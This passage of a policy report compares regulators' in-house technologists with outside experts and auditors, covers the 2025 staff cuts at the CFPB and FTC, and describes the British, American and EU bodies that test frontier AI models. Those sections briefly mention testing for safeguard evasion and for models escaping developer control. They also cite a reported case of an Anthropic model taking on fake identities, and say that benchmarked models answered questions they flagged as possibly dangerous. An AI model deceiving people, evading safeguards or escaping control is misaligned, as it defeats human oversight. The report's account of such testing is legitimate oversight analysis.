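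Independence would not guarantee speed either. Ireland's data protection authority is legally independent and is the lead authority for most of the large American platforms, but Zenner and Koomen cite the campaigner Max Schrems's finding that it has never completed an inquiry into Google. They accept that an independent agency also needs staff and money. The fees already provide the money, so a new agency's first problem would probably be finding staff.

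## When does an agency need its own staff instead of outside auditors and experts?

An agency that can't hire enough technologists can have other people do much of the work. The law can make companies pay audit firms to check their systems. An agency can hire expert witnesses, and academics and campaigners sometimes investigate at their own expense. Every large competition agency also has economists who work with data. The table roughly compares these options with a technologist unit.

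| Option | Cost to the agency | Independence from the company | Access | Speed | What the agency learns for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firm paid by the company | Low: staff time to read reports | Weak | Broad, if the law requires it | Usually one report a year | Only what the auditor writes down |
| Expert witness hired by the agency | High, and hard to predict | Strong | What the agency or court obtains | Months to produce a report | Little, unless staff work closely with the expert |
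| Academics and civil society | Almost nothing | Usually strong | Public data, plus what the law or company allows | Days for a simple outside test, years for some research | Published methods and results |
| The agency's economists | Salaries it already pays | Strong | Everything the agency can compel | Can start at once | Most of it stays in the agency |
| Technologist unit | New salaries and equipment | Strong | Everything the agency can compel | Can start at once, if anyone is free | Most of it stays, until people leave |

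### How a hired expert helped to beat Trivago

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) won its case against Trivago with the help of a hired expert. Trivago promised in television advertisements to find people their ideal hotel "for the best price". For each hotel, the site showed one offer in large green type and put the rest in smaller type or behind a button. About 93% of clicks went to the green offer, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). Booking sites paid Trivago for each click, and the ACCC alleged that these payments were the main factor in choosing which offer to show in green.

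In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), each side called a computer science expert. The ACCC chose Victor Bajanov of the analytics firm Quantium, and Trivago chose David Parkes, a Harvard professor. Both experts analysed Trivago's data for four cities on three dates. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment records that they agreed on the central fact that in 66.8% of listings, Trivago had put a more expensive offer in the top position when a cheaper one existed.

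The harm to most customers was smaller than that figure suggests. The top offer was priced within 1% of the cheapest in 63.1% of listings, and more than 10% above it in only about 11%. The 66.8% also includes cheaper offers that Trivago never displayed, for example because the booking site had agreed to pay too little per click.

The experts disagreed about how much the payment per click mattered. Bajanov trained a model to predict which offer would win, and found that the payment had a relative importance of 53% to 59% and the room price no more than 1%. Parkes changed the inputs to Trivago's own algorithm and checked whether the winning offer changed. He found that price mattered most, at 46% to 60%, followed by the payment, at 34% to 45%.

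Parkes explained the difference with the example of apartments for rent in his neighbourhood. Landlords who ask too much get no visitors, so all the apartments that people consider cost about the same. Someone who analysed only those apartments might conclude that tenants care about natural light but not rent. Similarly, booking sites had to offer a competitive price to have any chance of the top position, and the payment often decided which of them got it.

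The experts eventually agreed that each method was valid for a different question. Even Parkes's figures showed that the payment was a very significant factor, so the judge didn't have to choose between the methods. Trivago lost at trial in January 2020, and the Federal Court of Australia dismissed its appeal that November. In April 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in penalties, about half of the A$90 million or more that the ACCC had sought and about three times the maximum Trivago had proposed. Trivago also had to pay the ACCC's costs.

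The ACCC won the trial a year before it reorganised around a data and intelligence branch, so an agency can win a difficult case about an algorithm without a large unit of technologists. The case took about four years from when the ACCC filed its claim to when the court imposed the penalty, but much of that time was spent in court, which in-house staff could not have shortened.

An expert can analyse only what the parties obtain. Trivago adjusted each payment using a score that it said measured the quality of the booking site's landing page. Neither expert could check how Trivago calculated the score. Trivago called no employees to explain it, so the judge refused to accept that it worked as described. That helped the ACCC in court, but in an investigation the agency would want to know what the score actually measured, and would need someone who knew to ask for the formula.

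### What experts cost

Outside experts are expensive, and agencies struggle to predict how much they will cost. The FTC spent $82.5 million on expert witnesses in the five financial years to 2020, according to MLex's *US FTC expert witness costs consistently higher than anticipated*. A 2019 audit found that the agency paid an average of more than $750 an hour for an expert and more than $280 for each of the expert's support staff. Support staff can do much of the work. In the Trivago case, it emerged during the trial that a consulting firm had given Parkes substantial help with his reports.

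In the last of those five years, the FTC spent three times what it had budgeted for expert witnesses, according to *FTC expert witness costs consistently higher than anticipated* (Perera and Ebersole, 2021). The agency's inspector general had already warned about the effect of those costs on future technology cases, according to *Big Tech's Complexity Will Strain FTC Resources, Agency Warns* (Bloomberg Law, 2019).

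According to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC’s Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026), the agency has made significant progress in controlling expert costs. Case teams must now justify hiring outside experts, and in-house experts served in 18 competition cases between 2022 and 2025. But expert costs remain hard to plan for, because the agency can't foresee how many companies will try to merge or how many will settle.

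Those 18 cases are limited evidence for technologist units because most of the in-house experts were probably economists. In a 2019 audit, the inspector general had asked the FTC's Bureau of Economics to plan for using its own staff as witnesses, and under its latest strategic plan the agency aims to save money by training in-house economists, according to MLex (2026). The cases show that staff can replace some outside experts, but not that an agency's engineers could replace a computer scientist like Parkes.

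The price difference is still large. The CMA's lead data scientist costs it about £80,000 a year in salary and pension, or roughly $105,000. At $750 an hour, the same money would buy about 140 hours of an outside expert's time, less than four weeks of full-time work. An employee also needs equipment and a manager, and the agency pays them even when it has no suitable case. But an agency that regularly needs more than two or three months of technical work a year would probably save money by hiring someone.

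In court, an expert's independence and specialist knowledge matter as well as cost. Lawyers in the Trivago trial suggested that each expert was partial, even though neither worked for the side that called him. The judge rejected this, but an agency employee would be easier to accuse of partiality. A professor may also know more about a particular method than anyone an agency could afford to employ permanently.

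### When an economist is enough

Once an agency has a clean table of Trivago's listings, an economist can easily count how often the top offer cost more than the cheapest one. Hunt acknowledged that economists can learn the technology too, but a technologist usually gets to the important details sooner.

A small agency with one digital case every few years may do better training an economist than competing with industry for an engineer. If a case depends on reading source code or re-running a model, the economist would need help from a technologist inside or outside the agency.

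### Do 79% positive audits mean better compliance?

The largest platforms choose and pay the firms that audit them each year under the Digital Services Act. These firms can send large teams, so their audits can cover far more duties than the Commission's staff could check.

The second round of audits, published in late 2025, reported fewer bad results than the first, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which took the figures from the audit firm KPMG.

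| Auditors' opinions on individual duties | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Companies may have fixed real problems after the first round, but they may also have learned what paperwork auditors want, or auditors may have become more lenient. The group also grew from 19 services to 23, so the figures don't track the same services over time. KPMG, like the other large accounting firms, has a commercial interest in the reputation of audits. That is no reason to think it miscounted, but its figures are not an independent assessment of its own industry.

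Auditors gave a negative overall opinion to 19 of the 21 services whose second-round reports had appeared. Most services apparently passed most of their duties but failed at least one. A negative opinion on a minor duty counts the same in these figures as one on a serious risk to children, so the figures can't show whether users became any safer.

One audit is easier to assess because the Commission examined the same system, X's advertising archive. X said its auditors had found the archive compliant, but the Commission fined the company partly over it. The auditors may have read an unclear rule more loosely. Still, a user could discover the 200-second wait for a report by trying to download one.

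Terzis and colleagues warned in 2024 that the EU's audit system would give auditors reasons to be lenient. The company being audited writes the first draft of the auditor's benchmarks, and an auditor who thinks a benchmark could be better can still give a "positive with comments" opinion. The rules also let a platform hire the firm that audits its accounts, and Terzis and colleagues asked whether such a firm would hesitate to publish a negative opinion on the recommender systems of a client like Google. Auditors can hire specialists to examine algorithms, but those specialists depend on the large firms for future work, and the public may never learn if a firm softened their conclusions.

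Evidence from other industries supports this concern. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them instead of the company they were auditing. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to pick a lenient one. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. But familiarity also has a benefit, because an auditor may need a long time to understand a complicated company.

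Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them, with a public board to set standards and discipline bad auditors. The EU could do this fairly cheaply because the Commission already collects an annual fee from platforms. If the law were changed, the Commission could use part of that money to have auditors it chose repeat a random sample of the checks. If the second auditors reached the same conclusions, the rise to 79% would be much more convincing.

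The companies published a third round of reports in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the reports legalistic, long and often hard to understand, and their outlet built an AI tool to search them. The Commission's staff also have to read the reports critically, so the Commission still needs its own technologists even though companies pay for audits.

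### Researchers who choose their own questions

Academics and campaigners can find problems that a public body has overlooked. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how accuracy varied between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues say this changed because of outside researchers, whose Gender Shades study compared such groups. The institute then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

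Independent research costs an agency nothing, and the company being studied doesn't choose the researchers. The volunteers who tested Instacart and the French researcher whose sample helped the Commission's case against X both gave regulators useful evidence. But independent researchers decide what to study and when to publish, so an agency can't make them meet its deadlines.

Their access is also fragile. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and AlgorithmWatch said Instagram had threatened it with legal action. In July 2025 the Commission adopted detailed rules that let approved researchers request data the largest platforms don't publish. These rules should help with studies of particular risks, but Terzis and colleagues noted that it was unclear how far the right to data would extend to the systems themselves. Each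 request also has to go through a national regulator, which needs someone who can judge whether the data would answer the researcher's question and whether a platform has a good reason to refuse.

Raji and colleagues want more outsiders to take part in audits because regulators lack the capacity to do them all, which is an argument for using both agency staff and outside auditors. They cite a 2022 bill in Congress that would have created 75 new posts at the FTC, and many of their proposals, such as a national system for reporting incidents, would give public staff more to do.

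### Does it take inside knowledge to buy outside help?

Supporters of technologist units sometimes argue that an agency needs its own experts even to hire outside experts well. The FTC's experience supports part of this claim. Its lawyers usually oversee contracts with expert witnesses, and the FTC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FTC Resources and Support for Expert Witness Contracting Officer Representatives* (2023) found that the lawyers' training had little relevance to the job. Only one of 11 online training resources dealt with hiring experts, and it had a single slide on contract types. Many experts charge by the hour and have little incentive to work fewer hours, so someone at the agency has to judge whether the hours were necessary.

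But the audit found too little knowledge of contracts, which a good procurement officer could supply. It did not compare technical cases run with and without technologists, or show that poorly trained lawyers had bought bad evidence.

The Trivago case is a better test because the expert's instructions are public. Bajanov received nine questions. One was how often Trivago put a more expensive offer first, and both sides accepted the resulting figure of 66.8%. Another was about the "weighting or relative importance" of the factors in the algorithm. This could mean which factors explained the winning offers on the three dates, or which factors wouldLead to a different winning offer if they changed. Bajanov answered one version and Parkes the other, and much of their written and oral evidence was about the difference. A technologist who read the draft questions might have split this one in two.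 The ACCC still won, but the ambiguity took up some of its time.

The agency also got useful evidence without an expert. In January 2018 it had ordered Trivago to state how often visitors used different parts of the site. Writing that order required an understanding of the page, but not of the code behind it. Trivago answered that people had clicked on the green offer in 20 million sessions but had opened the list of other deals in only 4.7 million. The judge accepted these figures as support for the ACCC's argument about how prominent the green offer was.

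An agency can hire outside experts without having a technologist on staff, but it is likely to waste less of their time if it has one. One or two technologists could draft the questions, check the invoices and make sure the company hands over the right data. A full unit makes more sense when an agency has several digital cases at once, has to decide which suspicions to pursue before it has enough evidence to brief an expert, or has to monitor companies for years.

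Even the Trivago case left the ACCC with some monitoring to do. Until April 2027, a court order bars Trivago from presenting its top offer as the cheapest or most attractive when it isn't. Checking the top offer against offers the site doesn't display requires Trivago's data, though anyone can compare it with the others on the page.

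## What happened to the American units after January 2025, and what protects a unit?

A court order that restrains a company for years is of little use if nobody at the agency can check whether the company is complying. Within six weeks of the change of administration on 20 January 2025, the CFPB dismissed most or all of its technologists, and the FTC dismissed some of its Office of Technology staff.

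### The CFPB's team

The CFPB began hiring technologists in 2022. On 13 February 2025 it dismissed up to 20 of them, according to the news service Context. They had investigated AI, algorithms and confusing designs. Erie Meyer, who had resigned as chief technologist six days earlier, said this was all or very nearly all of the team. The team members couldn't give an exact number because they had lost access to their work accounts.

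The bureau was also trying to dismiss most of its other staff, and employee organisations and consumer groups sued. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Modify the Stay Pending Appeal* (2026), a federal judge ordered the bureau on 28 March 2025 to rehire everyone it had dismissed and barred it from mass layoffs, but two weeks later an appeals court suspended part of that order. The bureau no longer had to take back anyone it judged, after an individual assessment, to be unnecessary for its legal duties. Technologists were easy to exclude under that test because the law that created the bureau doesn't require it to employ any.

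At first the appeals court also let the bureau dismiss more people under the same test. It withdrew that permission on 28 April, after disputes over what counted as an assessment, but kept the exception for people who had already lost their jobs. Staff who were still employed then were therefore much safer than colleagues who had lost their jobs in February.

In March 2026 the bureau adopted a new plan that would cut its staff from 1,174 to 556, or by 53%. In June the full appeals court refused to let the plan go ahead immediately, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). Reuters put the cut at about two-thirds, which is right if measured from the 1,723 permanent posts in the 2025 budget, but many of those posts were already empty.

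The appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge but kept the appeal open (law firm Orrick, 2026). In July both sides agreed to pause the dispute over the plan until the Senate had confirmed a new director, who could then decide whether to pursue it. The ban on mass layoffs stays in force during the pause, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU jointly seek and obtain stay of litigation* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee approved the nominee, Brian Johnson, on a party-line vote in September (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). If the Senate has not confirmed a director by 3 January 2027, the two sides must tell the judge the next day whether they want the pause to continue.

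The plan has staffing tables for every division, and none lists a technologist unit. The office with the most similar name, Technology and Innovation, had 127 staff, but it is the IT department, which handles laptops, cybersecurity and the complaints system. The technologist team appears to be gone. Some of its dismissed members may have returned to other offices, but there is no public confirmation that any did.

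### What is left at the FTC

In February 2025 the FTC replaced Nguyen as technology chief with Jake Denton, a former researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025). Around 1 March the agency dismissed about a dozen people from four offices, including the Office of Technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff*, which does not give a figure for each office.

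Many more people left by choice. The agency offered staff incentives to resign, and about 250 left in the financial year to September 2025, nearly double the usual number, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General. That year includes almost four months under the previous leadership. Axios (2025) noted in May that the FTC had lost far fewer people than other agencies.

The FTC's Office of Technology still exists. The agency's *Bureau Directors* lists Ian Mason as its acting chief, and the office's web page describes specialists in security, software engineering, data science and AI. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, sent to Congress in April 2026, lists it among the offices that support the agency's bureaus. The request's summary table divides the money by goal rather than by office, so the office's absence from it isn't a sign of decline. The agency doesn't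 appear to publish how many people work there.

New hiring has mostly been for other skills. Between the change of administration and September 2025, the FTC hired three attorneys. By February 2026 it had added one more and was bringing in 15 attorneys, 10 paralegals and seven statisticians. Statisticians can analyse a company's logs but usually cannot read its code or challenge its engineers. The agency also won a $14.6 million federal grant to build a data analysis system, as part of its effort to control the cost of expert witnesses. It will need people who can use such a system when the nine companies it questioned about pricing in October 2026 reply.

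### The case for the cuts

The financial argument is strongest at the FTC, where both the inspector general and the administration have made it. Any chair would have struggled to keep all the staff on the agency's budget. That budget rose from $310 million in 2019 to $430 million in 2023, and the agency hired about 175 people. In 2024 Congress cut the budget by 1% and provided no extra money for a 5.2% staff pay rise. For 2026 Congress provided $383.6 million, and the agency must spend at least $10 million of that on a new law about removing intimate images from websites.

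The FTC also managed with between 1,100 and 1,160 full-time posts throughout the 2010s, so a return to about 1,100 would be normal for it. But it had few technologists in those years, and in 2023 it justified the new office by saying the old arrangement no longer worked. Its leaders seem to want somewhat more than the old size, since they asked for 1,183 posts in 2027.

At the CFPB, the argument was mainly about what the bureau should do. Russell Vought, then its acting director, told Congress in July 2026 that he had taken over a "weaponized" agency, according to Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026). In its staffing plan, the bureau accuses the previous director, Rohit Chopra, of adding about 100 enforcement staff and pursuing cases on untested legal theories. The new leadership wanted to concentrate on fraud with identifiable victims and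 avoid duplicating the states' work. It dropped 19 public cases and pointed out that state attorneys general had continued some of them and won good results for consumers.

One of these changes is that the bureau will no longer pursue discrimination on statistical evidence alone. Its January 2025 findings on credit card models rested almost entirely on such evidence. A new government is entitled to make this choice, but it reduces the bureau's need for technologists who can test credit models.

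Cost is a poor explanation for dismissing this team. The bureau's 2025 budget allowed $526.4 million for pay, or about $305,000 for each permanent post. At that rate, 20 technologists would cost about $6 million a year, less than 1% of the total budget of $806.4 million.

The claim that the bureau as a whole could not afford its staff has also weakened. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice told the appeals court that the bureau would run short of money by the last quarter of the year. In July the bureau's chief financial officer declared that, because of savings and resignations, it could pay its current staff indefinitely if spending rose no faster than a national index of employment costs. The bureau did have to shrink, but by July it had shrunk enough, and the case for cutting its staff to 556 rested on policy.

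### The case against them

Critics expected companies to take advantage of weaker oversight. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Context that it would embolden fraudsters. A dismissed employee said harm was more likely to grow if nobody at the bureau understood the underlying technology. The bureau also had unresolved matters involving large technology firms, including an investigation into Meta's use of financial data for advertising and a dispute over whether the bureau could supervise Google Pay.

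Former staff and campaigners made these predictions within days or weeks of the dismissals, and nobody seems to have measured the harm since. AP's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026) described the bureau as largely inoperable since Trump's return, so it is hard to separate the effects of losing 20 technologists from the effects of everything else that stopped.

The bureau's plan offers some support for the fear that firms will go unsupervised. It examined 46 banks and similar institutions in 2024 and planned 42 such examinations for 2026, but examinations of other financial companies fall from 61 to 22. Those companies include payment apps and online lenders, whose products are mostly software, so the bureau is cutting back most where a technologist would be most useful. However, its leaders could have made the same decision even if the whole team had stayed.

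The loss of knowledge may last longer than the loss of staff. A new director could perhaps hire 20 technologists in a year, but they would have to learn how each lender's system works from files that their predecessors are no longer there to explain. Recruitment could also be harder, because applicants who remember February 2025 may worry about how long the job will last.

### Why the units were easy to cut

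New federal employees usually serve a probationary period of a year or two, when an agency can dismiss them with few formalities. The administration started its government-wide cuts with probationary employees. Nextgov/FCW connected the FTC dismissals to those cuts but did not report how many of the dozen were on probation. The Office of Technology was only two years old, so recent hires probably made up a larger share of its staff than they did in the agency's older bureaus.

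No law required the units, either. The administration told agency heads to look for work that no statute required, and the FTC had set up the Office of Technology on its own initiative. The agency's chief technologist post had already lapsed once. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2020) shows the post under the chairman's name and marks it vacant, nine years after Felten first filled it.

Both teams were closely associated with a leader whom the new administration opposed. Khan had appointed Nguyen, and Meyer had issued public statements jointly with Chopra. In its plan, the CFPB criticizes Chopra's "hiring spree" and expansive agenda. An agency head who champions a unit can start it quickly, without waiting for Congress, but the next head can treat it as a predecessor's project. Meyer had also left before the dismissals, so the CFPB team had lost its most obvious defender.

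The FTC was also vulnerable because Congress sets its budget every year, and the agency had hired permanent staff during a funding increase that lasted only three years.

### Would a law have saved them?

Congress requires the CFPB to have certain offices, so the bureau's 2026 plan is a fair test of how much a legal basis protects a unit. The courts have so far blocked the plan, but it shows what the leadership thought the law allowed.

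| Office | Does the law require it? | Staff in March 2026 | Staff under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Response | Yes | 116 | 81 |
| Research | Yes | 40 | 30 |
| Financial Education | Yes | 11 | 9 |
| Fair Lending and Equal Opportunity | Yes | 10 | 4 |
| Minority and Women Inclusion | Yes | 14 | 2 |
| Ombudsman | Yes, one post | 5 | 1 |
| Legal Division | No | 62 | 60 |
| External Affairs | Only in part | 30 | 5 |
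| Director's financial analysts | No | 6 | 0 |

Every office required by law would remain, but one would have two people. The Legal Division, which the law doesn't require, would keep almost all its staff because the leadership wanted lawyers. The bureau met its legal duty to have an ombudsman for private student loans by giving the title to the deputy director.

A law that only required an agency to have a chief technologist would do little, because a hostile director could give the title to the head of IT. Congress could go further and specify the work, for example by requiring the agency to test a certain number of algorithmic systems each year and report the results. The agency would then need people who can do the testing. A simpler measure would be to require the agency to publish how many technologists it employs, which would at least let outsiders notice a cut.

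### Fees and other protected money

The CFPB had unusually secure funding because its money comes from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal ceiling, and doesn't need a yearly vote in Congress. In July 2025 Congress lowered that ceiling from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 expenses, adjusted for inflation. This left the bureau $466.8 million for 2026, less than the $677.5 million it said it needed that year to keep obeying the court's order. Secure funding had protected the bureau from Congress for over a decade, but it didn't protect staff from the bureau's own director. The technologists had lost their jobs five months before Congress lowered the ceiling.

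Fees from industry have a similar limit. The FTC expects fees, mostly from companies that notify it of mergers, to cover 71% of its 2027 budget request. Congress still decides how much the agency may spend in total, so the fees mainly reduce the cost to taxpayers. Fee income also depends on how many companies want to merge, and the FTC expects about $24 million less from merger fees than in its baseline.

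The fees the European Commission charges large platforms are better protection, because the law ties them to the cost of supervising those platforms. But this protection has not been tested under a Commission that wants to supervise less, and in 2025 the Commission underspent even without intending to.

### Permanent jobs and several clients

Career posts helped protect staff at the CFPB, who have kept their jobs since April 2025 partly because employee organisations could go to court for them. The bureau's IT department still lost 24% of its staff through retirements and resignations, although the court had banned layoffs for most of that time. Managers can also make a job harder to keep. The bureau has closed its regional offices and plans to make employees work from Washington, which Consumer Finance Monitor thought looked like a backhanded way to reduce staff.

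France's PEReN has another kind of protection because it works for several ministries and regulators. If one loses interest, the others still need its help and have a reason to defend it. A single director could not have closed it in an afternoon. But the economy ministry is, in effect, its only funder, so its other clients could object to a cut but not prevent it. PEReN would be safer if each regulator paid for a share of the staff, though a regulator short of money might then be the first to withdraw. No French government has tried to close PEReN, so nobody knows how well its clients would defend it.

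### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC once had a protection that the CFPB lacked. Its commissioners served seven-year terms, and by law the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these grounds, and Slaughter sued.

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, enforces more than 80 laws and collects billions of dollars in penalties. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president, they concluded, the president must be able to remove the people who use it. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection from removal. Justice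 Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson.

The president can now also remove the heads of many other independent agencies at will, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve may be an exception. On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to contest her dismissal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

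The decision concerned commissioners and did not settle whether an agency may dismiss its engineers. The FTC told its inspector general beforehand that a ruling for the president would not affect its daily work, which is probably true for a technologist in the middle of a case. The dismissals at the Office of Technology came before the president removed Slaughter and Bedoya, so the commissioners' old protection from removal had not prevented those dismissals.

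It did ensure that someone inside the agency could object in public, as two Republican commissioners did over the surveillance pricing study in January 2025. By April 2026 the FTC had only two commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, so there might be no commissioner to write a dissent if a chair closed the Office of Technology now.

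## Which public bodies examine frontier AI models, and with what powers and staff?

Ministers and officials chose to create the British and American government bodies that test frontier AI models, just as officials chose to create the FTC's Office of Technology. No law requires these testing bodies, and neither can force a company to hand over a model. The European Union's AI Office has had that power since August 2026. California and New York have laws that make companies report risks to state officials, but those officials can't test a model themselves. The outsiders with the deepest access work for private organisations, under voluntary agreements with the AI companies.

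### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has reported a budget of about £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100, about twice as many people as the CMA's whole unit had in 2022. Its staff test whether a model could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, whether users can get around its safeguards, and whether it might escape its developer's control.

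Companies often let the institute test a model before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it gave the British and American institutes and several private labs early versions of o3, which it released in April 2025, as well as the final candidates for release. Testing early versions gives the company time to fix any problems found, but only the final version shows what customers will use.

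OpenAI said it reports assessors' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide how much the public learns from them. The institute also publishes some results. In late 2024 it released joint reports with its American counterpart on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A 2026 report described an Anthropic model taking on "multiple fake identities", according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). The institute relies on Anthropic's cooperation but evidently still published an unflattering result, although outsiders can't know what it may have left out.

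If a company refuses access, the institute can still test the product from outside once it is on sale. It can also examine models whose developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. But it can't see an unreleased model or find out how a company uses its models internally.

### The American centre and the White House

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. It started as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. In 2024 Congress allowed it up to $10 million, a small fraction of the British institute's budget. By November 2026 it was still "tiny", had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to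 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

The centre had already published substantial work. In September 2025, for example, it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone could download the weights.

The most recent results come from a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed with the centre and released in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules, where the same knowledge could produce something useful or dangerous. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. The models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. They usually answered even when they identified a question as one that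 might be dangerous.

This is useful evidence about safeguards, but it doesn't show whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. The first benchmark came 20 months after the partnership was announced. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones. A government that keeps its questions secret can trust the scores more, but outsiders then have less information with which to check them.

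The centre's independence is in doubt. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting to the White House may give the centre's findings more influence, but it also brings the testing closer to people with political reasons to welcome or suppress a result.

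A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would give the centre a legal basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the centre harder to abolish. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, included similar text. Under that draft, a politician, the commerce secretary, would still appoint the centre's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

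### A voluntary system that may not feel voluntary

The most sensitive American testing takes place outside the centre. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government preview powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order set up classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to each of those models before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

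The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both writes the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. The extra check would take time, which matters if the government has only 30 days.

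The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. A company may hesitate to release a model while the government has concerns, even if no law forbids the release. But outsiders can't tell how much choice companies have without seeing the text.

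Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to American models even if the companies wanted to keep providing it.

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Companies had already pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

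### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is part of DG Connect, the European Commission department that also enforces the Digital Services Act. The Commission has put the office's staff at more than 125, but they also write guidance, fund research and promote the use of AI, so many fewer can test a frontier model. The office can draw on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. In 2025 it also offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including tests for particular risks.

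The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A model counts as one of these by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gives the Commission three main powers, which the AI Office uses on its behalf:

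- **Documents and answers (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The scientific panel can ask it to make a demand.
- **Evaluations (Article 92).** The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can demand access through a programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work.
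- **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found. It can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses a demand can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with 1% under the Digital Services Act. Before making a demand, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, much as the CMA discusses draft demands with firms.

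The power to evaluate is the strongest in the list, because European officials or their experts can choose the test and run it themselves. But a programming interface doesn't show what happened during training, and source code doesn't include the model's weights. The Act doesn't mention weights, so a company might dispute that "technical means and tools" covers them.

Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act give the AI Office no power to enter a company's offices or make engineers attend an interview. They also apply mainly to models that companies put on the EU market, so the Office may be unable to examine a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices, even if that model is more capable than anything on sale.

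In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, and to give the AI Office direct oversight of more products that companies build on their own models. The proposal would not postpone the enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

The AI Office appears to have issued no fines and forced no withdrawals in its first four months of enforcement. That is too soon to judge it, since even the quickest case under the Digital Services Act took three and a half months. The office may also have already used its Article 91 power to demand documents, since it can do so without announcing it.

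### Reports to California and New York

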